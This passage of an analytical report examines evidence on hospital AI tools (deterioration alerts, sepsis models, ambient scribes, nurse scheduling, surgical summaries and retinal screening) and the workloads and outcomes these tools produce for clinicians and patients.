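| Hospital stays with an alert | 12.9% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 76.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Median warning time | 11 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |

A missed patient counts as zero hours of warning, which partly explains why the Epic index does so badly on warning time. At a lower threshold, the index found almost as many deteriorating patients as eCART but flagged 47,710 more hospital stays. That averages about 28 extra patients a day across the seven hospitals over the whole study, or nearly three hours of daily work at six minutes per patient.

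Edelson and Churpek have a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it, so they had an interest in the outcome. Clinicians could see the Epic index during the study, and at four hospitals the RRT nurses received alerts on their phones. If a warning led a doctor to treat a patient in time to avoid intensive care, the study would have counted that warning as a false alarm. Two earlier studies, which defined deterioration differently, seemed to favour the Epic index over NEWS.

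### The same index in use

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, chose the Epic index and reported a large fall in deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group decided to alert the RRT rather than the attending physician or bedside nurse to limit administrative work and avoid delays. When a patient's score reaches 60, the software texts the RRT members the main reason for the alert. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that withhold unnecessary messages, for instance when the patient is already in intensive care or has triggered another alert within six hours.

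The results, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of these patients' stays with an RRT activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the launch, while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

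As at Duke, other changes in the same period may have contributed. RWJBarnabas was completing its move to Epic's record system and expected to finish in October 2024, seven months after the index went live across the group. A new record system can change how often staff enter vital signs, and so how many mildly ill patients reach a score of 60. If more of them do, the death rate falls. The adjustment for illness should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Deaths in hospital also fall if more dying patients go to a hospice instead.

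The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, the hospitals had about 12 more RRT activations and between four and five fewer deaths. If the extra activations explained the whole fall in deaths, more than one in three of them would have saved a life. That is hard to believe, because the extra activations did not clearly increase the use of intensive care. The RRT may also have reached some patients earlier than it otherwise would have, and ward staff may have become more alert. The researchers credit a combination of training, awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the RRT.

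A study of the same index at another hospital found a cleverer way to separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered four general medicine units where an alert started a shared procedure for nurses and physicians. According to Edelson and colleagues, the hospital was Stanford's and the alert threshold was 65. A patient whose score reaches 64 is probably about as ill as one whose score reaches 66, but only the second sets off an alert. If patients just above the threshold do better than those just below it, the alert and the response to it are the likely reason. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design.

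The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted. At the threshold, the intervention was associated with 10.4 percentage points fewer escalations, meaning RRT activations, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests. The 95% confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to those with much higher scores, and it reflects the combined effect of the alert and the procedure.

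RWJBarnabas treats more RRT activations as a sign that its system works, whereas the Stanford study counts an activation as a bad outcome. Both views can make sense. At Stanford, a nurse and a doctor who talked early may have solved the problem without the RRT. But the combined figure would also improve if staff had become more reluctant to call for help.

### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California designed their alert process to keep alerts away from ward staff. Every hour, their Advance Alert Monitor estimates how likely a patient is to die on the ward or need unplanned intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes how a specially trained nurse, working remotely, then reads the patient's chart and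 contacts a rapid response team (RRT) nurse at the hospital. The RRT nurse examines the patient and calls the physician, who can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that staff complete the agreed steps.

Clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see the scores, but Kaiser hid them when it extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, to prevent alert fatigue. Kaiser Permanente (2020) stresses that the remote nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. The RRT nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients, unlike the nurses at Duke, who fitted their calls around other duties.

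An alert therefore passes through two nurses before it reaches a doctor. Kaiser's model predicts deterioration 12 hours ahead, which leaves time for these handovers. Kaiser also keeps the number of alerts low, at one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A hospital with 200 patients would get about six a day, compared with 45 in the illustration above. Keeping alerts this low limits sensitivity to 49%, so the system misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

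Kaiser introduced the programme in stages between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar could compare 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient's score was just as high but the hospital had not yet started the programme. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients. Patients who never triggered an alert did not die more often, so the extra attention to some patients does not seem to have harmed the others.

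This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because hospitals that were still waiting show how death rates were changing anyway. Counting deaths for 30 days also captures patients who leave for a hospice and die there. But Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the order of the rest for practical reasons.

Escobar could not find out how the programme saved lives. Vital-sign checks, treatments and patients' instructions about resuscitation hardly differed between the two groups. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, which is a benefit but doesn't explain why fewer died. The staff may have acted sooner in ways that weren't recorded. Escobar also accepts that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have reduced deaths, in which case the alerts might have mattered little.

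Few hospitals could copy this arrangement, since Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. But a hospital may not need such a large team to benefit. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a staggered launch at three South Korean secondary hospitals, a type that often lacks the money and staff to keep a rapid response system going. The software uses only four routine vital signs. Across 164,761 admissions, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent with the software, and deaths in hospital were 15% less frequent.

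### Scores that require no response

The CONCERN system bases its predictions on nurses' behaviour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* gives paleness and small changes in mental state as examples of what nurses notice before the vital signs change. A nurse worried about a patient tends to check on him more often and write more in the record than the rules require. A machine learning model detects these patterns in the charting and turns them into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Every nurse, physician and other prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon, but it doesn't interrupt anyone.

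Some of Duke's physicians complained that Sepsis Watch flagged what they already suspected. CONCERN also draws on what clinicians already think, but it passes a nurse's worry on to a doctor who may not know about it. The nurse doesn't have to find the doctor and make the case by phone.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or carry on as usual. The hospitals did not change their rules for calling for help. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients on units with the icon died at a 36% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.644) and went home sooner. They were also 25% more likely to need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which would make sense if staff recognised problems earlier. NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95%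 without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

Random assignment rules out many of the alternative explanations that complicate the other studies, but the trial's death count needs careful interpretation. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. More transfers could therefore make the number of deaths look smaller than it was.

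A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. If the patients with the icon had fared like the others, they would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unplanned transfers, but they had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients had later died, they would account for less than half of the 133-death difference. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, so the trial assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This blurs the comparison somewhat.

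Another randomised trial of a passive display found no benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, studied 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The model used continuous heart and breathing measurements, and a screen showed how each patient's risk was changing. According to the trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, the researchers assigned patients by room, and staff were to chart the score and mention it on rounds but did not have to do anything in particular when it rose.

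The scores did contain information, since patients whose risk spiked sharply stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest. But Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference between the study groups in the main outcome, the number of hours free of serious events such as death, cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care.

Clinicians partly undid the random assignment by moving 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays. Sicker patients tended to go to the beds with displays. The analysis excluded data from these 11% after they moved. The clinicians seem to have valued the display, but moving patients made its effect harder to measure. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the display is useless, but it shows that good training and a visible score do not guarantee a measurable benefit.

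Neither the Virginia display nor CONCERN required staff to respond, so the lack of a requirement alone does not explain why the Virginia display failed. The two trials also differed in their patients, their models and the information their scores gave staff. A heart ward that already monitors its patients continuously may have less to gain from another display than a general ward where a nurse's worry goes unnoticed.

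### The Epic sepsis model

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis. It performed poorly in a 2021 validation at an outside hospital system, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% among admitted patients. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, later tested the first version of the model in two public emergency departments in Houston. The software there showed a pop-up to any doctor or nurse who opened the chart of a patient with a high enough score.

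During 2023, the pop-up appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, and 550 of those patients developed sepsis within the next six hours. Its sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. The two departments together had alerts for about 20 patients a day, one or two of whom developed sepsis within six hours. Counting sepsis at any time during the hospital stay raises the PPV to 31%, but many of those alerts came too late to help. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

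Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. Every case was therefore one that a doctor had at least suspected, so the study can't show whether the model would catch sepsis that doctors overlook. The alerts may also have prompted some of the orders, which would make the model look better than it was.

In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic sepsis model, and all six ignored it. One emergency physician said that relying on it would put her department three to four hours behind. She also estimated that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. Others did not know what they were supposed to do in response to the score. Only one of the six knew that the software could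 show which factors had raised a score.

They could ignore the advice, but someone still had to deal with the alert. Nurses had to record that treatment had already started or that they had told a physician. They could silence the warning, but only for 15 or 30 minutes. Unlike the nurses at Duke, who explained the model's scores to doctors, staff here had to record explanations of the doctors' decisions in the software. This extra work benefits neither the staff nor the patient.

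Six people recruited through colleagues and acquaintances can't represent all users, and Zhang and colleagues were designing an alternative to the Epic model. But the complaint about late warnings agrees with the timing that researchers measured directly in Houston.

### Whether the workflow matters more than the model

People who introduce these tools often say that the workflow matters more than the model's accuracy. The Yale and New Jersey studies give this view only limited support. The Epic index ranked near the bottom at Yale, yet its use in New Jersey was associated with fewer deaths. But the Yale study did not measure whether any score saved lives, and the New Jersey study did not test a better score. Paging the RRT with eCART's alerts might have saved more patients, or the same number with less work.

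Other evidence suggests that paging the RRT is not the decisive step. Escobar cites an earlier randomised trial, smaller than the Kaiser study, in which software alerted an RRT. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change. Alerts to doctors can work. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The physicians received a warning when a model used a heart tracing to identify a patient at high risk of dying, and the trial met its primary outcome.

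The benefit is the product of two rates: how often the model flags deteriorating patients in time, and how often staff respond properly to those alerts. If a model flags 80% of these patients in time and staff respond properly to 30% of the alerts, 24% of deteriorating patients get help because of the tool. Improving the model so that it flags 90% raises that figure only to 27%, while getting staff to respond to 40% of the alerts raises it to 32%. Improving the workflow helps more patients in this example because the response rate is the lower of the two. With a model that flags 15% in time, as in Houston, even a perfect response could not help more than 15% of deteriorating patients.

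The two factors also affect each other. A less accurate model produces more false alarms for the same number of correct ones, which adds to alert fatigue. A hospital can protect its ward staff by paying remote nurses to filter the alerts, as Kaiser does, but it then pays for the time those nurses spend on false alarms. Changing who receives the alerts can't make up for a warning that comes after the doctor has started treatment.

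To find out how much the recipient matters, a hospital would have to run one model at one threshold and decide at random who gets each alert. None of these studies did that. In a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, alerts went either to the patient's own nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. But Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a comparison between patients whose alerts were sent, to either group, and patients whose alerts the software generated but did not send, so the study could show whether sending an alert helps but not who should receive it.

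## Notes, messages and nursing tasks: who does the work and who checks it

Software that drafts a note or draws up a rota takes over a task that somebody already had, whereas an alert adds a new one. A person still has to check the draft or rota, and some people are much better placed to do that than others. A doctor can tell when a draft note about her own consultation is wrong because she was there. A nurse who reads a summary of an operation without having been there may have to ring the surgeon to check it.

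### From the recording to the signature

An ambient scribe often runs on the clinician's phone. After the patient agrees to be recorded, the software transcribes the conversation and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, and is then responsible for the note, including any remaining mistakes.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot with 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health. Patients consented aloud, and the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so anyone checking a note against the conversation had to do it within that time. The clinicians rated 494 of the roughly 25,600 notes. About a fifth of the rated notes needed no editing, 84% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, and roughly 8% needed changes to more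 than half. Just under 5% got one of the two lowest marks for accuracy. The ratings can't reflect mistakes that the clinicians failed to notice, and those mistakes stay in the record.

Checking and correcting drafts takes up some of the time the software saves. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, clinicians spent 36.3% of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But the visits were not significantly shorter, and the clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the draft. One doctor quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* valued the tool for taking notes but said it "simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing".

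Some doctors already had a person writing their notes before they had an AI scribe. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that 250 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, used to have virtual scribes, people who write the note from another location. After UW Health introduced an ambient scribe, that number fell to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million. The other 215 clinicians still check a draft written for them, and the main change is that software writes it instead of a person.

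### Minutes saved and burnout

Two randomised trials of ambient scribes appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a UCLA trial, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe for two months. The physicians with a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. The other trial, in Wisconsin, gave Abridge's scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. It accepted only clinicians willing to use the tool.

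In a Duke study, *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two products in random order. The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who received access to a scribe and those who did not. In the table below, the times come from the software's logs and the burnout scores from surveys. The Wisconsin results come from Consultant360's report, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

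| Study | Time spent on notes (measured) | Burnout or exhaustion (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 238 physicians | Nabla: 9.5% less. DAX: no clear change | Exhaustion down 0.23 points (Nabla) and 0.32 (DAX) on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Wisconsin, 66 clinicians | 22 minutes less per day | Exhaustion and disengagement down 0.44 points on a five-point scale |
| Duke, 160 clinicians | Product B saved 3 minutes more per day than product A | Down with both products |
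| Five centres, 8,581 clinicians | 16 minutes less per eight hours of scheduled patient time | Not measured |
| Hawaii, 79 clinicians | 14 minutes less per day among frequent users | Share with symptoms down from 59.5% to 50.6%, not statistically significant |

At UCLA, DAX saved no measurable time, yet its users reported at least as much relief as Nabla's users, so time savings can't fully explain the relief. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. The ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed after the trial described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may answer a burnout survey more positively.

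Studies without a comparison group produce larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a survey of 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that fall might have happened without the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Over the same period, the time for colleagues without a scribe fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so scribe users saved only about 12 seconds more per visit.

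*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, finds low-certainty evidence that AI scribes save time. The effect on burnout varies so much between studies that a hospital introducing a scribe could see no improvement.

The trials provide less evidence about errors. UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with an average of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They also reported one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Both averages come from ratings, so they don't show how many notes contain a mistake or how serious the mistakes are.

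### Where the saved time went

A doctor who saves 16 minutes a day could see more patients or go home earlier. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more visits per week, although none of the five centres required them to see more patients. Their total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours, less than the 16 minutes they saved on notes. They may have spent the difference on other work in the record, such as answering messages or checking older notes.

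For a clinician with 20 scheduled hours a week, the weekly reduction in EHR time is about 34 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra visits use up about 15 of those minutes. The study did not track what happened to the rest. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

There is only weak evidence that AI tools reduce doctors' "pajama time", the evening hours they spend on records, although vendors and hospitals often promise this. At the five centres, work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which was not statistically significant, though some alternative analyses did find a reduction. Chowdhury and colleagues found that evening work at Duke was largely unaffected. In Wisconsin it seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but converting the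 data to a standard eight-hour day distorted some of the readings. When Afshar and Baumann left out the highest 3% of readings, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

Clinicians often believe they have saved far more time than the logs show. Before the Hawaii pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and only six said so afterwards. The logs of frequent users show a drop from 27 to 24 minutes a day, which could be chance. The logs and the survey cover somewhat different groups, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the clinicians misjudged the time, and that the scribe may still have helped by easing their mental load. On a 20-point scale, the clinicians' ratings of the mental demand of their notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6.

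They also felt better able to give patients their undivided attention, but their patients reported little difference. Among frequent users' patients, 92.6% said before the pilot that the clinician had definitely listened carefully, compared with 93.2% during it. The scores were already so high that there was little room for improvement.

### Whether scribes raise bills

US insurers pay doctors more for complex visits, and the note has to show that a visit was complex, so an AI scribe that writes down more can bring in more money. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. It measures billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that determine how much a service pays. Physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more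 RVUs per week than the others, worth about $3,044 a year.

Part of that came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week, and part from billing 0.04 more RVUs per visit. For a physician with 25 visits a week, the higher billing adds one RVU a week, roughly half the increase. Rotenstein's team, using a somewhat different measure at five centres, put the extra revenue at $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. In both studies, doctors chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those already planning to see more patients may have been keener to sign up.

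Higher bills may be accurate. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or describe their decisions too briefly, and a scribe can capture what they omitted. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders scored how well the diagnoses on the bill matched the note. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. But the score doesn't check the note against the consultation, so a note that mentions too much could still score well. In Hawaii, notes grew by 7% with the scribe.

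Vendors increasingly advertise the extra revenue. Dai and colleagues cite a report from Abridge that physicians at one Virginia health system billed 11% more RVUs with Abridge's scribe. Insurers have begun to respond. In October 2025, Cigna started automatically reducing many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Holmgren's study found no increase in rejected claims, but its data end in April 2025, and an insurer can pay less for a claim without rejecting it.

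This creates more checking for other people. An insurer's software checks the note, and the hospital's billing staff have to contest the reductions they disagree with. Dai and colleagues want doctors to actively review each diagnosis before signing, and hospitals to compare a random sample of notes with the audio. Both would improve the notes but use up some of the time the scribe saved.

### Drafted replies to patients

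Software that drafts messages has the same problem on a smaller scale. UCLA Health's *AI tools are reducing burnout* reports that the health system already uses software to draft replies to patients' medical questions.

The clinician has to read every draft but saves time only on the usable ones. Suppose reading a draft takes 20 seconds and a usable one saves 60 seconds of typing. The average saving per message is then:

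seconds saved = 60 × share of drafts that are usable − 20

The tool neither saves nor adds time when a third of the drafts are usable. It saves ten seconds per message if half are usable, but adds eight seconds per message if only a fifth are, which comes to more than six minutes on a day with 50 messages.

A clinician could lose those six minutes and still find the tool helpful. Editing a polite paragraph takes less effort than composing one at the end of a long day, and a well-worded draft to an anxious patient is easier to remember than 40 others that each took a few seconds to dismiss. The Hawaii clinicians' estimates of their evening work show how much such impressions can differ from the logs. A hospital that times only the writing would also miss the extra work, because clinicians do it while reading.

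### The nurse in AI Now's report

Most of what is known about AI in nursing comes from focus groups, surveys and disputes with employers, which can't show how many minutes a task takes. The most detailed recent account is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute. It opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional composite based on the experiences of real nurses.

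Susan had asked not to work this shift, but after looking all week she found nobody who could override the scheduling software. When she enters one patient's room, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, tells her to check on somebody else who might fall. Later she checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. A program meant to explain discharge instructions can't understand an older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at the screen. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

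These are repair tasks like those the rapid response nurses did at Duke, but Susan has to deal with several tools at once. The virtual nurse also reverses the arrangement at Kaiser, where remote nurses screen alerts to reduce interruptions for ward staff.

Wells and Park built an inventory of the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day, using focus groups with nurses and a review of industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from a workshop. They grouped the tools by their function in the workplace and examined three in depth: Timpani, a scheduling system; Oxevision, a patient-monitoring device; and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals are introducing such tools haphazardly, and that nurses often have to work with untested ones without knowing who is responsible if a tool makes a mistake.

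This method can identify tasks that managers don't know about, but it can't show how common they are or how long they take. Susan is a composite, which makes frequency even harder to judge, because her problems may not all have happened to one nurse in one night. AI Now is also a critic of the industry. *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's health research as "action-oriented" and lists worker dignity and democratic accountability among its concerns. That is a reason to look for other evidence on each point, and some exists for scheduling.

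The inventory also leaves out older scoring tools that add up points by fixed rules, though these can create as much work as machine learning does. Duke's earlier sepsis alert used one, and staff cancelled most of the alerts.

### HCA's scheduling tool

HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company, developed its own AI scheduling tool, Timpani, which nearly 80 of its hospitals use. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* describes how Timpani forecasts the number of patients and proposes a schedule that accounts for nurses' skills and preferences. Twenter's *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (October 2026) reported that nurses at several locations had complained that their shift preferences were ignored and had raised concerns about staffing.

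HCA says that people remain in charge of the schedule and that the tool accommodates nurses' wishes. According to the record-software company MEDITECH, a nurse leader reviews every final schedule, and the hospitals have granted 98% of nurses' requests not to work a particular shift. That figure dates from when only nine hospitals used Timpani, so it isn't evidence against complaints from the many hospitals that have adopted it since. It also covers only requests for time off, not other preferences a nurse may have, such as working days instead of nights.

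Even if the figure still holds, both sides could be right. If 1,000 nurses each make two requests a month, a 98% success rate means 40 monthly refusals. These matter less if a nurse with a good reason can quickly find someone to change the schedule.

HCA Healthcare says that Timpani has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours since 2023, leaving them more time to support their nurses. This is plausible, because drawing up a rota by hand is tedious. But the figure doesn't include the time nurses spend swapping shifts or appealing against them. If Susan's week of searching resembles what real nurses do, some of the work has moved from managers to nurses.

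*Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified three-year contracts that give them a say in how the company introduces AI.

### Summaries of surgery

At Children's Health in Dallas, surgeons use an AI tool that summarises their notes for the intensive care nurses who receive patients after surgery. A team of nurses there compared the AI summaries with the surgeons' own. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that the nurses evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities and rated the AI versions higher on seven, including thoroughness and usefulness. The AI summaries spelled out abbreviations in plain English, but they took longer to read and were not always accurate or up to date.

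Those two weaknesses are more serious than the count of seven to two makes them look. A receiving nurse can see at once that a summary is badly organised, but can't tell from the text that a drug dose changed after the surgeon typed the note. Clear writing may make an outdated summary more convincing. Lindsey Patto, one of the presenters, said some of the AI text makes nurses pause and wonder whether it is what the surgeon meant. They then have to find the surgeon to check, or risk acting on a mistake.

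The surgeon could check the summary much more reliably, but that would add to their work. The nurses at Children's Health are now working with the surgeons to improve the tool. Their ratings measure the quality of the text, not whether patients did better.

### What nurses and their leaders say

In a 2026 survey that Twenter covered, the share of nurses who use AI every day had doubled. Daily use suggests that many nurses find the tools worth using, though some may have no choice. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports that in another 2026 survey, 65% of hospital nursing professionals said AI tracked their behaviour. One of Duke's emergency physicians had a similar sense of being watched by Sepsis Watch. Neither survey measured workload.

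Call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente object to software that manages their work and to limits on call length. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), they say these pressures are a risk to patients, but they can't tell whether anyone has been harmed because they lose contact with the patient when the call ends. A public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints about call times. This is weak reassurance, since a patient who got poor advice on a short call might not know the time limit was to blame. Kaiser told reporters that it doesn't share details of its internal technology.

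Training is uneven too. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a survey report, found that emergency, intensive care and medical-surgical nurses were among the least likely to feel adequately prepared for the tools on their units. It also cites a warning from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI is "an unreliable safety strategy". The American Nurses Association's principles, as summarised by HIT Consultant, instead hold that nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions and must understand how a tool produces its output. Few nurses could meet the second condition with a tool like Sepsis Watch, which gives no reasons for its output.

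Nurses who criticize AI do not necessarily reject it altogether. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* notes that National Nurses United, which has been more outspoken about AI than most US unions, does not rule out that AI could help its members. A cancer nurse quoted in Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* complained of so many false alarms that she could hardly tell which alerts were accurate. In the same article, Michelle Collins, the dean of a nursing college, argued that people make mistakes too and that it would be foolish to reject the technology completely.

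*Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, from the consultancy McKinsey, argues that hospitals will benefit fully from AI tools only if they redistribute work between nurses, other staff and software. AI Now makes a similar observation about how much the tools change nursing, but sees the change as a danger.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is hopeful about sepsis models, which can combine a slowly rising heart rate with a line in a nurse's notes and an old infection in the record. He worries that developers build tools without nurses and so make nurses' work more burdensome (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He wants a triage nurse to take part whenever a hospital redesigns triage, because an informatics specialist may not know how an alert affects someone while they are assessing a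 patient.

Goettl also describes an extra task that ambient scribes create for nurses. A doctor's consultation is mostly talk, but nurses do much of their work in silence, so the microphone can't pick it up. Nurses would have to learn to describe their care aloud as they give it, which might add to the record some of the work that Star and Strauss found easy to overlook. On a children's ward, the software also has to work out which voice is the patient's.

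## Screening and image reading: who reads, and which patients get seen

Hospitals use AI image-reading software in several ways, and each divides the work differently. A breast screening programme that normally has two radiologists read every mammogram can replace one of them with the software. A hospital with a backlog of X-rays can use it to move suspicious ones to the front of the queue. In a clinic without an eye doctor, the software's results can determine which patients have to travel to see one.

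These choices also affect which patients get care and how soon. A patient with a suspicious X-ray still needs a CT appointment, however fast somebody reports the X-ray. A cautious referral rule can fill a hospital's appointments with healthy people.

### Photographs that the software would not grade

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that the country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at local clinics and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed software that identified the eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle,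 give a result within minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google's researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the software. The nurses had always assessed the photographs themselves first. Most felt able to tell whether a patient had the disease, but their skill varied and they were less sure how to judge its severity.

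In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too blurred or dark to grade reliably, partly because many clinics had no room they could darken. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see an eye specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. This frustrated nurses when they could read the photograph themselves and saw no disease. Some discouraged patients from joining the study, to spare them a needless trip.

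At some clinics, slow internet connections meant that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. If every patient needs one photograph per eye, the uploads for 200 patients take about seven to ten hours. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

The referral rule for ungradable photographs can matter more than the software's accuracy. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 need treatment. The software can't grade the photographs of 200 patients, including 10 of the 50 who need treatment. Among the other 800, it flags 36 of the 40 who need treatment and 38 who don't. The hospital has 130 appointments that month and fills them in order of referral. The middle column of the table assumes that a specialist working remotely can read the photographs of 160 of the 200 patients the software couldn't grade, and that the other 40 still have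 to travel.

| | Refer all 200 | Specialist checks the 200 photographs first | Send all 200 home until the next screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 274 | 122 | 74 |
| Referred, and need treatment | 46 | 46 | 36 |
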